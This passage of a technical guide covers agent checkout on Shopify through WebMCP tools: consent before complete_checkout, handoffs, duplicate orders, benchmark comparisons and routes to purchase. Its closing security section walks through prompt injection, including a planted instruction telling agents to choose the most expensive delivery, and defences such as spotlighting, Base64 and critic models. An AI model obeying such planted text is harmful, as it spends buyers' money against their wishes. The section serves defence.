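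Sending the full checkout can overwrite changes the buyer makes on the page at the same time. Suppose Maya corrects her street number just after the agent reads the checkout. If the agent then sends its full copy with express delivery selected, it puts the old street number back. Shopify describes a safeguard against this for the storefront's `update_cart`, but not for `update_checkout`. Reading the checkout right before each update makes a conflict less likely, but the agent still needs to check the result.

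The agent should also preserve existing values within a field. If Maya had already entered a code for free delivery and the agent sent only `MUGS10`, the new list of codes could replace the old one. The agent should send both codes so the checkout can determine whether they work together.

### Declared fields and the Korean customs code

Some orders need information that UCP's standard fields don't cover. An agent provides this through declared fields, an extension to UCP. Shopify's example is the personal customs code for shipments to South Korea.

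The Korea Customs Service issues this code to people who import goods for their own use, and customs officers use it to identify a parcel's recipient. According to Shopify's *International shipping considerations*, the code applies to orders shipped to South Korea from another country. For example, the checkout needs the code if a store ships mugs to a buyer in Seoul from a warehouse in Oregon, but not if it ships them from a warehouse in Busan.

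An agent can't work this out from the delivery address alone, because it may not know where the merchant keeps its stock. Instead, the checkout declares each extra field and provides its definition. The agent reads the definition, asks the buyer for the value and submits it with `update_checkout`, so a developer doesn't need to program the agent with Korea's customs rules.

Suppose Maya sends the two mugs to a friend in Seoul instead. Her agent enters the friend's address, and the updated checkout includes a definition for the customs code. Maya probably doesn't know the code, so the agent asks her to get it from her friend. An agent should not make up a code, because one in the right format might pass the checkout's validation, and the parcel could then get stuck at customs.

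Agents that build a cart on a server can submit the value earlier. If the cart accepts it, the value carries forward into the checkout, so the buyer doesn't have to provide it twice. After the purchase, the value becomes a read-only field on the order, so the agent can't edit it if the buyer notices a mistake.

Shopify checkouts also ask for other local details. Shopify's *Localized Fields API*, which lets apps read these details at checkout, gives Brazilian tax numbers as an example. The checkout can also ask for the buyer's Portuguese tax number when an order ships into Portugal from abroad. Shopify's explanation of declared fields for agent developers mentions only the Korean code, so agents may not be able to fill in all of these details through the tools.

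If a buyer fills in the optional tax fields on an order from a merchant in Mexico, the merchant must issue an invoice. An agent that has the buyer's tax number on file should therefore ask before adding it to an order that doesn't need it.

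## Placing the order: complete_checkout and the buyer's consent

Once a checkout has the status `ready_for_complete`, the agent can turn it into an order by calling `complete_checkout`. Shopify instructs agent developers to first "show the buyer the current order and total, and get their permission", as McSaveney quotes it. This makes the agent responsible for asking, and neither Shopify's overview of its checkout tools nor its tool list describes any check that the agent has asked.

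### From a ready checkout to an order

Maya Lopez, the buyer in the invented purchase, has two mugs in her checkout and has chosen express delivery, for a total of $46.40. Suppose she is logged in to Shop Pay and has picked a saved card, so the checkout is ready. Her agent then takes four steps:

1. It calls `get_checkout` to make sure that it has the current order and total.
2. It shows Maya the order and asks whether to place it.
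3. If she agrees, it calls `complete_checkout`.
4. It reads the result, which may be an order, an error, or a requirement that Maya do something on the page.

Shopify's instruction covers only the order and the total, but the agent should also show Maya the delivery address and the card. She may have several of each saved in Shop Pay, so she could approve the correct total without noticing that the parcel will go to her old flat.

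Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a merchant can also mark a product warning, such as an allergen notice, as a disclosure. The agent's software must then display the warning next to the product and must not hide it. If it can't, it must send the buyer to the merchant's page. A browser agent already has that page open, but a buyer who approves the order from a chat panel may never look at it.

Maya's permission covers only the order she saw. If she takes an hour to reply, her discount code may have expired, and the total would then be $50.00. The agent should read the checkout again after she answers, and ask again if anything has changed. An instruction given in advance, such as "buy the mugs if they come to less than $50", doesn't meet Shopify's requirement, because Maya hasn't seen the current order.

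When the purchase succeeds, the checkout's status becomes `completed` and the object includes the order. UCP also has a `complete_in_progress` status, which means that the merchant's system has accepted the request and is still processing it. The agent shouldn't tell Maya yet that she has bought the mugs. Shopify leaves this status out of its own list of unfinished states, so browser agents may rarely see it, but developers should still handle it.

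The purchase can also fail at the last moment. UCP has standard error codes for common failures such as `payment_failed` and `out_of_stock`, and recommends that merchants mark them as problems the agent can help resolve. If Maya's card fails, the agent can offer her another saved card, but should get her permission again before charging it. If one of the mugs has sold out, the agent has to return to the storefront to correct the cart.

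### Who checks that the buyer agreed

The following code is a simplified version of what an agent's developer might write:

```js
const shown = await callTool("get_checkout");
const approved = await askBuyer(shown);
const current = await callTool("get_checkout");

if (approved && sameOrder(shown, current)) {
  await callTool("complete_checkout");
}
```

The developer would also write the three helper functions. `callTool` runs one of the page's tools (the example leaves out the inputs), `askBuyer` shows Maya the order and waits for her answer, and `sameOrder` checks that the order hasn't changed since. `askBuyer` runs in the agent's software, where the checkout page can't detect it, so the page would receive the same call to `complete_checkout` even if the developer left the question out.

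Some press accounts made the buyer's control sound firmer than it is. Loupia, for example, wrote that the user keeps the final approval. Other accounts said that Shopify attempts the order after the agent reports the buyer's approval, which is closer to how the tool works. The agent's report doesn't prove that the buyer approved anything. An agent could mistake a remark about the mugs, such as "those look great", for permission to buy them. A badly built agent could fail to ask the buyer, and text on a page could manipulate an agent into buying something.

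Shopify runs the checkout's usual validation and asks agent developers to sign their browser's requests with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets a website verify who operates an automated visitor. A signature can show which company's agent placed Maya's order, but not that Maya approved it. The signature could still help after a complaint, because Shopify sets an agent's access and rate limits partly by how the agent identifies itself.

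Weiss's December article for Shopify presents consent as an advantage of WebMCP, because the checkout can return data indicating that the buyer must approve. If the merchant then makes the buyer act on the page, it has its own evidence of consent. If an order has no such requirement, the merchant has only the agent's claim that the buyer consented.

On the server, Shopify restricts who can complete a purchase. According to Shopify's *Agentic commerce has arrived*, a company that directly uses UCP manages the buyer's consent itself and needs Shopify's permission to complete checkouts inside its agent. The developers of Gratos, a gifting platform, ran into this restriction. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, they wrote that they could create and update checkouts, but attempts to complete one failed with the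 error `checkout_completion_ineligible`.

Shopify's descriptions of the browser tools mention no similar approval process. Shopify may consider one unnecessary because the buyer is logged in and can watch the page. That reasoning is weaker when the agent works in a background tab or a cloud browser.

UCP has a stricter rule. The user has to finalize the checkout by hand through a "trusted UI", unless the merchant and the agent both support the AP2 Mandates extension. AP2 is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, and a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the buyer authorized. The merchant can verify the signature, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim. Shopify's descriptions of the browser tools don't mention mandates, which leaves the trusted UI as the only option. A confirmation box with a button, built into the agent or the browser, might qualify.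 The case for a "yes" typed into a chat is weaker, because an AI model has to interpret it.

### What WebMCP offers for asking the user

WebMCP has several features that could prompt a request for permission, but none of them proves to the page that the user agreed.

The most relevant annotation is `consequentialHint`, but because it is only a hint, it doesn't force the browser or agent to ask the user before running the tool. Shopify doesn't say in its tool list whether `complete_checkout` has this annotation.

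An agent can also ask before calling any tool that lacks `readOnlyHint`. According to *WebMCP Tools*, from the documentation for the online ordering service storekit, an agent that respects the hint asks the customer before it makes a change. But a customer who has to approve every change to a basket may start approving requests without reading them, including the request to make the purchase. storekit leaves payment to the customer, so an agent that ignores the hint can fill a basket with the wrong food but can't pay for it.

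The submit button in the form interface also gives the user a chance to refuse, but Shopify's checkout tools almost certainly don't use that interface.

An early draft of the WebMCP specification included a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that let a running tool have the page ask the user a question before the tool continued. `complete_checkout` could use such a function to open the merchant's own confirmation box, even if the agent hadn't asked the buyer to confirm. But an agent that can operate the page might also be able to click the button in that box. A prompt that the browser displays outside the page, and that no agent can answer, would be better evidence of the buyer's consent. The standard's developers had not settled the matter when Weiss wrote in October, so merchants can't yet rely on WebMCP for proof of consent.

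### How the agent pays

The agent has two ways to deal with payment, and only one of them lets it finish the purchase alone.

The first is a card the buyer has saved in Shop Pay. Under UCP, a merchant can show an agent the buyer's saved payment methods only if the buyer has logged in. Once Maya logs in, the agent can select a card through `update_checkout`, ask for her permission and place the order. She doesn't have to touch the page unless something else requires it. This route is the fastest, and it also relies most on the agent asking for permission properly.

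The second is guest checkout, for buyers who don't use Shop Pay. The agent can fill in the billing address, but the buyer has to choose the payment method on the page. If the checkout then becomes `ready_for_complete`, either the agent or the buyer can place the order.

The agent can't enter a new card in either case. If Maya wants to pay with a new card, she has to type in the number herself. This is inconvenient, but it means she has no reason to paste the number into a chat with an AI model, where it might end up in the conversation's history. The tools also won't accept card details that an agent got elsewhere, which limits what it can do with them.

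### When the buyer has to step in

A handoff is when the agent stops and the buyer must act on the page. An agent on a server has to send the buyer a link. In the browser, the checkout is already open, so the buyer acts in the same tab. If the agent has been working in the background, it must first get the buyer's attention.

UCP distinguishes two reasons for a handoff. With `requires_buyer_input`, the checkout still lacks something the agent can't provide, such as a delivery time the buyer has to pick from the merchant's calendar. With `requires_buyer_review`, nothing is missing, but the merchant's policy or a regulation requires the buyer to authorize the order, so the merchant doesn't depend on the agent for consent. UCP's example is a merchant that wants extra verification for orders over $500.

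An agent should fix any problems it can before it hands the checkout to the buyer. If Maya's order has an invalid phone number and also needs her review, the agent should correct the number first, so that she only has to visit the page once.

When the agent reads the checkout again afterwards, as Shopify advises, what it should look for depends on what the buyer had to do:

| What the buyer does | What the agent should check next |
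| --- | --- |
| Logs in to Shop Pay | Which saved cards are available, and whether the delivery address or total has changed |
| Chooses a payment method as a guest | Whether the checkout is ready, or the buyer has already placed the order |
| Completes a bank's security check | Whether there is a receipt or a payment error |
| Reviews the order | Whether the buyer has edited anything, or has already placed the order |
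| Makes a choice in a checkout app | Whether the choice has added a charge, and whether anything is still missing |

If the buyer changes the order or the total during a handoff, the agent needs permission for the new version. The agent may have trouble telling when the buyer has finished. The `toolchange` event helps if the list of tools changes, but the buyer could choose a payment method without affecting that list. The agent can wait for the buyer to say they are done, or reread the checkout from time to time.

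The bank's security check is usually 3D Secure, in which the bank that issued the card asks the cardholder to approve an online payment, often in the bank's app or with a code. McSaveney reports that these checks are handed back to the human. A check normally appears after payment has started, so the agent may already have called `complete_checkout` when it learns that Maya has to respond. It shouldn't call the tool again while her bank is waiting for her answer.

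3D Secure gives Maya a chance to stop a purchase she didn't want, since the bank's request normally shows the merchant and the amount. But it can't reliably replace the agent's question, because banks approve many payments without contacting the cardholder, particularly when they consider the risk low.

Merchants can add their own review step. Shopify's *Set up order processing and archiving* describes a setting that sends buyers to a "Review order" page, where they can check and change the contact, delivery and payment details they entered before they complete the purchase. Shopify names a review step as one of the reasons for a handoff in the browser, so an agent probably has to stop at this page too. If it does, a merchant who can't turn off the checkout tools can still make sure that a person looks at each order, but buyers who shop without an agent also get the extra page.

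Checkout apps can interrupt a purchase in a similar way. A wine shop might use one to have buyers confirm their age, and a florist to ask for a card message. McSaveney advises store owners to look for such interruptions, because a sale might stall wherever the buyer has to act.

### Avoiding a second order

Suppose Maya's agent calls `complete_checkout` and her connection drops before the result arrives. It's then unclear whether she has bought the mugs. If the agent calls the tool again, she might pay twice.

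Shopify's server tools use a standard defence against duplicate orders called an idempotency key, a unique value that the agent creates for one attempt to place an order. According to Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol documentation for Checkout MCP, the agent must send this key with `complete_checkout`. If the agent has to repeat the call, it sends the same key so that the server can recognize the repeat and avoid creating another order.

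On the server, the key goes in the request's `meta`. The browser tools take no `meta`, so a browser agent can't send the key this way. The agent's main protection is that it always works on the one checkout open in the tab. In UCP, `completed` is a final status, so a checkout that has become an order can't become ready for payment again.

An agent that has lost a result should therefore find out what happened before it does anything else:

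1. Check which page is open and refresh the list of tools.
2. Call `get_checkout`. If it returns a receipt, the order went through, and the agent only has to tell the buyer.
3. If the status is `complete_in_progress`, wait and read the checkout again. UCP forbids a new attempt to complete or change the checkout at this stage. It lets the agent keep checking at reasonable intervals until the checkout expires.
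4. If the checkout is back at `incomplete` or `requires_escalation`, read the messages and deal with the problem.
5. If the status is still `ready_for_complete`, wait briefly and read it once more. If nothing has changed, tell the buyer what happened before trying again.

The same steps apply to a `null` result, which a successful order could well produce because the tab moves to the Thank you page.

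Cancelling a call also doesn't guarantee that the order stops, because the payment request may already have left the page. If Maya changes her mind a second after saying yes, the agent has to check for a receipt before telling her that it stopped the order. If it finds a receipt, she has to contact the merchant, because none of the browser tools can cancel an order.

These protections apply to a single checkout. If the agent loses the tab, fills a new cart with the same two mugs and opens a second checkout, Shopify has no obvious way to tell this from a buyer who wants four mugs. An idempotency key wouldn't help if the agent created a new one for the second checkout. Before starting over, the agent can use `manage_orders` on the storefront to open Maya's order history, or ask her to look for a confirmation email.

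### The 2025 rule on "buy-for-me" agents

Shopify had set limits on automated purchases more than a year before it released the checkout tools. In July 2025, it added a policy to its merchants' `robots.txt` files, which give a website's rules for automated visitors. The policy prohibited "buy-for-me" agents and any other automated process that completed a payment without a final review step. A `robots.txt` file can't block visitors, so the policy worked only if the companies that built agents chose to follow it.

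The storefront tools of August 2026 easily complied with the 2025 policy because they stopped before payment. With `complete_checkout`, an agent can make the payment itself. The policy's wording allows this, since it prohibited payment without a review, not every purchase by an agent. Maya still gets a final review because she sees her order and the total and can refuse. But the review can now take place in the agent's interface, where the merchant doesn't control what she sees. An agent might show her "2 mugs, $46.40" and leave out the returns policy that she would have seen next to the payment button.

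Shopify evidently accepts this kind of review, since it now instructs agents to carry it out. An agent that pays without asking would break both the 2025 policy and the 2026 instruction. Shopify can respond better than it could in 2025, because a signed request can identify the agent responsible. But unless the order triggers a handoff, the buyer will probably be the first to notice, when a confirmation email arrives for a purchase they never approved.

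## Tool calls compared with operating the page

An agent can change a delivery option without Shopify's tools by finding the option on the checkout page and clicking it, as a person would. Operating the page this way works on most websites, even if their developers haven't prepared for agents. But it usually takes more steps than a tool call, and at each step the agent can misread the page or click in the wrong place.

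### How an agent operates a page

Page operation is a loop. The agent's software captures the current state of the page and sends it to an AI model together with the buyer's request. The model responds with an action, such as a click, and the software carries it out. The action may have changed the page, so the software captures it again and goes back to the model. Researchers at Microsoft call this step-by-step approach the dominant one for web agents. In simplified code, it looks like this:

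```js
let page = await capturePage();
let action = await askModel(request, page);

while (action.type !== "finished") {
  await perform(action);
  page = await capturePage();
  action = await askModel(request, page);
}
```

Each use of `askModel` is a model call, in which the software sends information to the AI model and waits for an answer. Model calls usually account for most of the time and cost.

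Agents differ in what they capture. Mastercard, in its testing guidance for developers, sorts shopping agents partly on this basis. There are three common choices:

- A screenshot is a picture of the part of the page that is currently visible. The model responds with a position to click.
- The page's code includes text and controls that may be off screen. It can be very long, and the model has to process it again after each action.
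- The accessibility tree is a shorter description that the browser builds for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. It lists each control with its type and label, such as a radio button labelled "Express". It is less useful if the site's developers haven't labelled their controls.

Some agents use both screenshots and the accessibility tree, but adding screenshots doesn't always help. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, from the University of Mannheim, describes a shopping agent that reads only the accessibility tree and keeps notes in short-term memory between steps. The researchers turned off screenshots because adding them to the tree had made the agent perform worse in earlier experiments.

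### Switching to express delivery

In the invented purchase, Maya Lopez's checkout starts with standard delivery and a total of $38.40. She asks for express, which should bring the total to $46.40. An agent that uses screenshots might make the change in three model calls:

1. The model sees no delivery options in the screenshot and asks the software to scroll down.
2. The model finds the express option in a new screenshot and gives its position. The software clicks there.
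3. The model reads the new total in another screenshot and tells Maya.

The agent needs only two calls if the delivery options are already visible, or four if the checkout is still working out the total when the software takes the last screenshot. The model's answer in step 2 could be as simple as this:

```json
{ "action": "click", "x": 412, "y": 638 }
```

With the tools, the agent has already read the checkout object, which lists express delivery with an ID. The model outputs a request for `update_checkout` with that ID, and the agent's software runs the tool. The model then reads the new total from the returned object and reports it to Maya. This takes two model calls. The agent should also reread the checkout just before the update, but the software can do that without another model call.

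For a change this small, the tools save at most one or two model calls. They save more when the agent has to fill in a form. Maya's address has seven fields, and an agent operating the page might need a separate action for each, while `update_checkout` can send them all in one call. The difference is smaller for page-operating agents that can fill in several fields after a single model call.

Both methods can go wrong at each stage of the change:

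| Stage | Operating the page | Calling the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding express delivery | The model may match the label to the wrong button | The model may pick the wrong ID |
| Making the change | The page may move after the screenshot, so that the click lands on something else, or a pop-up may cover the button | The agent may send the input in a format the browser rejects, or leave out details that the update then clears |
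| Checking the result | The model may read the old total before the page updates | The agent may overlook a message in the checkout object |

A misplaced click often produces no error. If it lands on a link, the agent may only find out when the next screenshot shows a different page. A tool call with badly formatted input fails with an error that the agent's software can detect. However, a tool call can succeed and still do the wrong thing, such as removing the buyer's discount code.

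### What the agent and the buyer can see

An agent that operates the page has to infer the state of the checkout from how the page looks. A grey button may mean that a detail is missing, and the explanation may be in red text further up the page. An agent that uses the tools gets both the state and the explanation from the checkout object.

But the object doesn't contain everything on the page. Suppose the store posts a banner about a postal strike that will delay deliveries. An agent looking at a screenshot could tell Maya before she pays $14 for express delivery. An agent that relies on the tools might miss it unless the merchant also supplies the warning as a message.

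A page redesign causes more trouble for operating the page than for tool calls, because a tool can keep its name and inputs while the page changes. According to storekit, simulated clicks go wrong as soon as the layout changes. This is a bigger problem for a script that always clicks in the same place than for an AI model that looks at the page again and may find the button in its new position.

Tools can change too, as `update_cart` did in autumn 2026. An agent that rereads each tool's description before using it is more likely to adapt.

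Both methods act on the buyer's own tab, and the main difference for the buyer is what happens on the screen. When the agent operates the page, the buyer can watch it scroll, click and fill in fields, often more slowly than the buyer could, as Weiss points out. A tool can change several details at once, which is less tedious to watch but gives the buyer less time to spot an old address and stop the agent.

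### Shopify's 60-attempt benchmark

Shopify's checkout team compared the two methods by having agents attempt a checkout 60 times with each. Shopify reported these results:

| | WebMCP tools | Page operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Relative cost | 42 | 100 |

Using the tools was 2.7 times as fast as operating the page and 58% cheaper. Some advantage is expected, since an agent with tools can do the same work in fewer steps.

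Shopify ran the benchmark on its own test shops. McSaveney, who takes this detail from Search Engine Journal, calls this Shopify "marking its own homework", though he finds the direction of the result believable. Live stores could be harder than test shops for both methods, because they have newsletter pop-ups and cookie notices that can get in the way of an agent operating the page, and checkout apps that the tools can't use.

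Weiss's summaries of the benchmark don't specify the AI model, the exact task or the prompts, any of which could affect the size of the gap. A slow model would delay page operation more than tool calls, because page operation calls the model more often. The tools would have a larger advantage on a task with a long address form than on one where Shop Pay had already filled in the address.

The difference in success rates is weaker evidence than the difference in speed because it depends on only four failures. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, shows how easily chance could produce a result like this. Suppose that the method made no difference and the four failures fell at random among the 120 attempts. The probability that all four would fall in the same group is:

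```text
2 × (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (120 × 119 × 118 × 117) ≈ 0.12
```

This is the test's two-sided p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. If the test had been twice as large, with twice as many failures, all in page operation, the p-value would have been about 0.007.

Sixty successes out of 60 also don't show that the tools always work. An agent that failed 5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 60 attempts in a row, so the true failure rate with the tools could be nearly 5%. Page operation failed in 6.7% of attempts, and its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 16%, which overlaps with the range for the tools.

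These calculations treat each attempt as independent. If Shopify repeated the same purchase in the same few shops, one awkward button could have caused all four failures, and we could conclude even less about other checkouts.

### nekuda's tests on eight sites

nekuda ran a larger comparison in August 2026. nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) covers 49 tasks on eight sites, including an appointment-booking system, an events site and an invoicing system. nekuda tested ten agents, five with WebMCP tools and five that operated the page, for a total of 2,352 attempts. It is independent of Shopify but not a neutral party, since it makes a shopping extension for Chrome.

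| What the agent used | Successful attempts | Median time per task | Median cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebMCP tools (five agents) | 97–98% | 7–8 seconds | $0.004–$0.011 |
| Page code and screenshots (one agent) | 94% | 24 seconds | $0.091 |
| Screenshots only (three agents) | 86–91% | 23–45 seconds | $0.020–$0.108 |
| Accessibility tree only (one agent) | 84% | 22 seconds | $0.026 |

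In one task, nekuda asked agents to book a haircut at the earliest available time and gave them the customer's details. The Claude agents succeeded in all six attempts with each method. Their median attempt took 15 seconds and cost 3 cents with tools, compared with almost two minutes and 39 cents with screenshots.

Overall, the agents with tools succeeded in 1,004 of 1,029 attempts (98%), and those operating the page succeeded in 1,173 of 1,323 (89%). This is better evidence of a difference in reliability than Shopify's four failures, but many of the failed attempts came from a few tasks. Two questions about which services a studio offered accounted for 30 of the 150 failures among agents operating the page. On one of these questions, the three screenshot agents failed every time, while the accessibility-tree agent always succeeded. The services may have been inside a closed drop-down list,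 where a screenshot wouldn't show them.

The opposite happened when the agents tried to create a draft invoice. The accessibility-tree agent failed all six times, while the three screenshot agents succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. How well an agent operates a page therefore depends a great deal on whether its way of reading the page suits the site.

nekuda also grouped the tasks by length. In the next table, an agent has solved a task if it succeeded in most of its attempts, and each total counts every combination of task and agent.

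| Steps in the task | Solved with tools | Solved by page operation | Cost advantage of tools | Speed advantage of tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2, to answer a question | 105 of 105 | 92 of 105 | 6.0 times | 3.2 times |
| 3–5 | 80 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 7.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 6–10 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 10.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 8–15, to complete a transaction | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 11.7 times | 8.5 times |

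The cost advantage of tool calls grows with the length of the task because an agent operating the page has to process it again at every step, while a tool returns a small amount of data however long the task is.

The transactions are the tasks closest to a checkout, and agents with tools solved one fewer of them than agents operating the page. There were only four transactions, and all five agents with tools solved three of them: booking a haircut, booking and then cancelling a consultation, and registering two people for a workshop. All five failed the fourth, which at least one page-operating agent solved. A missing or faulty tool on that site would explain this. An agent with tools can be very reliable on one site and fail completely on another, depending on the tools the site's developers have provided.

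Tools also had little advantage when the answer was already on the screen. nekuda asked agents which workshop session started at 11:15. A Gemini agent answered from a screenshot in about 5 seconds for a fifth of a cent, while the GPT agent with tools cost the same and took slightly longer.

### The prospect of better models

Page operation should become more reliable as AI models improve. The best page-operating agent in nekuda's test already succeeded 94% of the time, and Shopify's 93%. If future agents rarely misread a page, merchants and browser makers might have little reason to maintain separate tools.

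Weiss accepts that the models will get better, but argues that people shouldn't need one of the most advanced models just to use a website. With tools, a simpler model might be enough, perhaps even one that runs on the buyer's own device. Weiss has a stake in this argument, since he worked on Shopify's storefront tools.

nekuda's results give his argument some support. The agents with tools all had similar success rates, although the cheapest cost less than half as much per task as the most expensive. Microsoft researchers also found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, performed strongly on the hard tasks of Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, when it had tools they had crafted. Those were not WebMCP tools, so the finding doesn't show how a small model would manage Shopify's checkout. It does suggest that well-designed tools can make up for some of a model's limitations.

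Better models won't necessarily remove the difference in speed, because a faster model speeds up both methods and operating the page still takes more model calls. The cost difference may matter less to buyers as prices fall. In nekuda's test, the most expensive screenshot agent cost about 10 cents more per task than the most expensive agent with tools, which is little on a $46.40 order. Over a million such tasks, a company would pay about $97,000 more.

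Agents might also learn to make their own tools. The Microsoft researchers had an agent work out how to do a task on a website and save the method as a script, which other agents could reuse with different inputs. Creating a script with GPT-5.4 cost $2.37 per task on average. The most expensive screenshot agent in nekuda's test cost 11 cents per task. At that rate, a script would recover its cost after about 22 uses, although the two tests involved different tasks.

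Many Shopify stores have similar checkouts, so one script could work on many of them. The agent's developer wouldn't have to wait for Shopify to offer a tool, but would have to repair the script whenever Shopify changed the page. Shopify can update the tools it maintains along with the checkout.

### What page operation can do that the tools cannot

An agent that operates the page can in principle use anything a person can use there. On a Shopify checkout, that includes what the tools leave to the buyer, such as entering a new card number, using checkout apps and completing business-to-business orders. Operating the page also works in Safari and Firefox, where agents can't yet use WebMCP, and on the many websites that offer no tools.

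Shopify doesn't want agents to fill these gaps by operating the page. Developers who respect this automate less, but they avoid sending the buyer's card number through an AI model or having the agent answer an age check the merchant meant for the buyer.

An agent that uses tools instead of operating the page may still need to read it. For example, `manage_orders` takes the buyer to their order history but, as Shopify describes it, doesn't return the orders as data. If Maya asks where her mugs are, the agent has to read the tracking information on the page or leave her to find it.

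Stores may also lack information that buyers want. Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is "Agent-Ready" By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents could build a checkout but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery and cancellation. An agent that can read the whole page may find the answer in a product description or a footer, but if the merchant hasn't published the answer, neither tool calls nor operating the page will help.

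### Checkout MCP and the choice between routes

An agent can also bypass the page and send its requests to the store's server through Checkout MCP. To buy Maya's mugs, the agent calls `create_checkout` with the product's ID and a quantity of two, and the server returns a new checkout with an ID for later calls. Switching to express delivery still takes one tool call, but no page has to be open on Maya's computer.

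| | Browser tools | Checkout MCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the agent runs | In the buyer's browser | On its developer's server |
| Which checkout it uses | The one open in the tab | One that the agent creates |
| Changing the items | The agent has to return to the storefront | The agent can do this within the checkout |
| Cancelling the checkout | Not possible with a tool | Possible with `cancel_checkout` |
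| What the buyer sees | The merchant's checkout page | The agent's own interface, until a handoff |
| If the buyer has to act | The buyer uses the page that is already open | The agent sends the buyer a link |

Shopify recommends Checkout MCP because it doesn't depend on the buyer's browser. The agent can create, update and complete a checkout wherever it runs, so a buyer could ask an agent on their phone to prepare an order and then put the phone away.

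Developers who use a server also don't have to handle differences between versions of Chrome, and they can use idempotency keys to protect against duplicate orders. Shopify doesn't mention these advantages in its recommendation, but they matter while WebMCP is still changing.

Checkout MCP requires more preparation. According to Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol documentation, an agent must authenticate and also link to its public profile in every request. Access tokens obtained with a developer's credentials expire after 60 minutes, and agents that use these tokens must also send the buyer's IP address with each request.

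Shopify limits calls to Checkout MCP more strictly than calls to Cart MCP, its server-side tools for shopping carts. If Maya is still deciding between one mug and two, the agent should therefore make the changes in a cart and create the checkout once she is ready to buy. The cart gives only estimated totals, but an agent can use it without authenticating.

Placing the order can also be harder on the server, because agents that use UCP directly need Shopify's approval, which doesn't seem to be required in the browser. A small developer might therefore be able to automate more of a purchase in the browser than through the route Shopify recommends.

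The browser tools also suit a buyer who is already shopping. If Maya has spent 20 minutes filling her cart, the agent can use that cart and any details she has entered, and she can take over at any point. Weiss considers this kind of shopping particularly important for merchants because the buyer stays on their site and sees their branding. With Checkout MCP, the buyer may see little of the store beyond what the agent shows.

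Since October 2026, developers have also been able to use Shop MCP, which runs on Shopify's servers and covers the purchase from product search to order history. Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* (2026) describes 17 tools, a catalogue of more than a billion products, and support for payments at stores outside Shopify. An agent can use Shop MCP to compare mugs from several merchants, but has to create a separate checkout for each one.

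Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* now recommends Shop MCP as the starting point for most agents and apps. Developers don't need an API key or their own UCP profile. If the buyer signs in with Shop, the agent can complete the purchase after the buyer confirms the total and selects a payment method. Otherwise, the buyer pays on the merchant's checkout page.

Shopify still suggests using UCP directly for companies that want to identify buyers only through their own accounts. Those companies must then manage buyer identity and match orders to their records themselves. Shopify suggests using the page's checkout tools for an agent already working in the buyer's tab.

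## Security risks and the defences against them

A browser agent reads text written by strangers while it has access to the buyer's accounts. On a Shopify checkout, that text includes product names and delivery notices, and the access may include a saved card. Agents that operate the page directly, without WebMCP tools, are in the same position, so most of these risks are older than WebMCP. The tools affect which text the agent reads and how quickly it can act if misled.

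### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the buyer. This can work because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the buyer's request and the store's text as one continuous text, and nothing in it reliably shows the model who wrote which part.

Google's (2026) security guidance for agent developers describes two ways malicious instructions can reach an agent through WebMCP. A malicious site can hide them in a tool's name, description or parameters, which the agent reads before it calls any tool. An honest site can also pass on instructions that someone else wrote, such as a customer who left a comment.

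The second is more likely with Shopify's tools, because Shopify writes their definitions but merchants and their suppliers write much of what they return:

| Tool | Text that others may have written |
| --- | --- |
| `search_catalog`, `get_product` | Product names and details, articles |
| `ask_business` | Store policies, FAQ pages |
| `get_checkout`, `update_checkout` | Product names, names of delivery options |

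Suppose the store where Maya Lopez buys her mugs has copied its product details from a supplier, and those details include an instruction for AI assistants to choose the most expensive delivery. Maya's agent reads the instruction while browsing. The instruction stays in the agent's conversation history, so it could affect the agent's choice at checkout even though it isn't on the checkout page.

Shopify tells developers to treat merchant and third-party text in tool results as data, not instructions. An agent still needs some of this text to do its job, such as a message that a valid postcode is needed or a declared field that requires a customs code from the buyer. The agent can use the text to learn what the checkout needs, but the text shouldn't change what the agent is trying to buy or where it sends the buyer's data.

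One way to apply this advice is spotlighting, which means marking untrusted text so that the model can recognize it. The simplest version wraps each tool result in tags:

```js
const result = await callTool("get_checkout");
const marked =
  "<untrusted>" + JSON.stringify(result) + "</untrusted>";
```

The developer also tells the model never to follow instructions between these tags. This adds few tokens, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can include it in the planted text, and the model may then trust whatever follows. For higher-risk content, Google suggests Base64, which rewrites text using a limited set of characters. This makes a planted tag unrecognizable as a tag, but the encoded text is about 33% longer. The model still has to decode the text to use it, so it could still obey planted instructions.

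Shopify's tool list doesn't show whether its tools carry the `untrustedContentHint` label, and an agent is safer if it doesn't rely on the label. Google's sample instructions for agents classify everything WebMCP returns as untrusted.

Google also recommends defences that don't rely on the shopping model's judgment. For example, an agent's software can reject any tool result above a set length, which leaves less room for planted text. Google's companion guide for website developers (2026) suggests keeping each result within 1,500 characters. A full checkout object could easily be longer than that, so an agent with a strict limit might reject a legitimate result from `get_checkout`.

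Another defence is a critic, a second AI model that checks each planned tool call against the buyer's request. The critic normally doesn't see the store's text, so the text can't mislead it. If Maya asked for delivery to her home and her agent is about to send a different address, the critic can block the call. But if she never mentioned delivery speed, the critic has no instruction to check express delivery against, and it may accept that as a reasonable choice.

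Huang (2025) points out in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* that a tool's input can also carry an injection attack against the site, especially if the site uses an AI agent to process it. `ask_business` could be exposed because it passes questions to the store's own question-answering tool, if there is one. A merchant whose tool uses an AI model should treat an agent's questions as untrusted too.

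### How often attacks succeed

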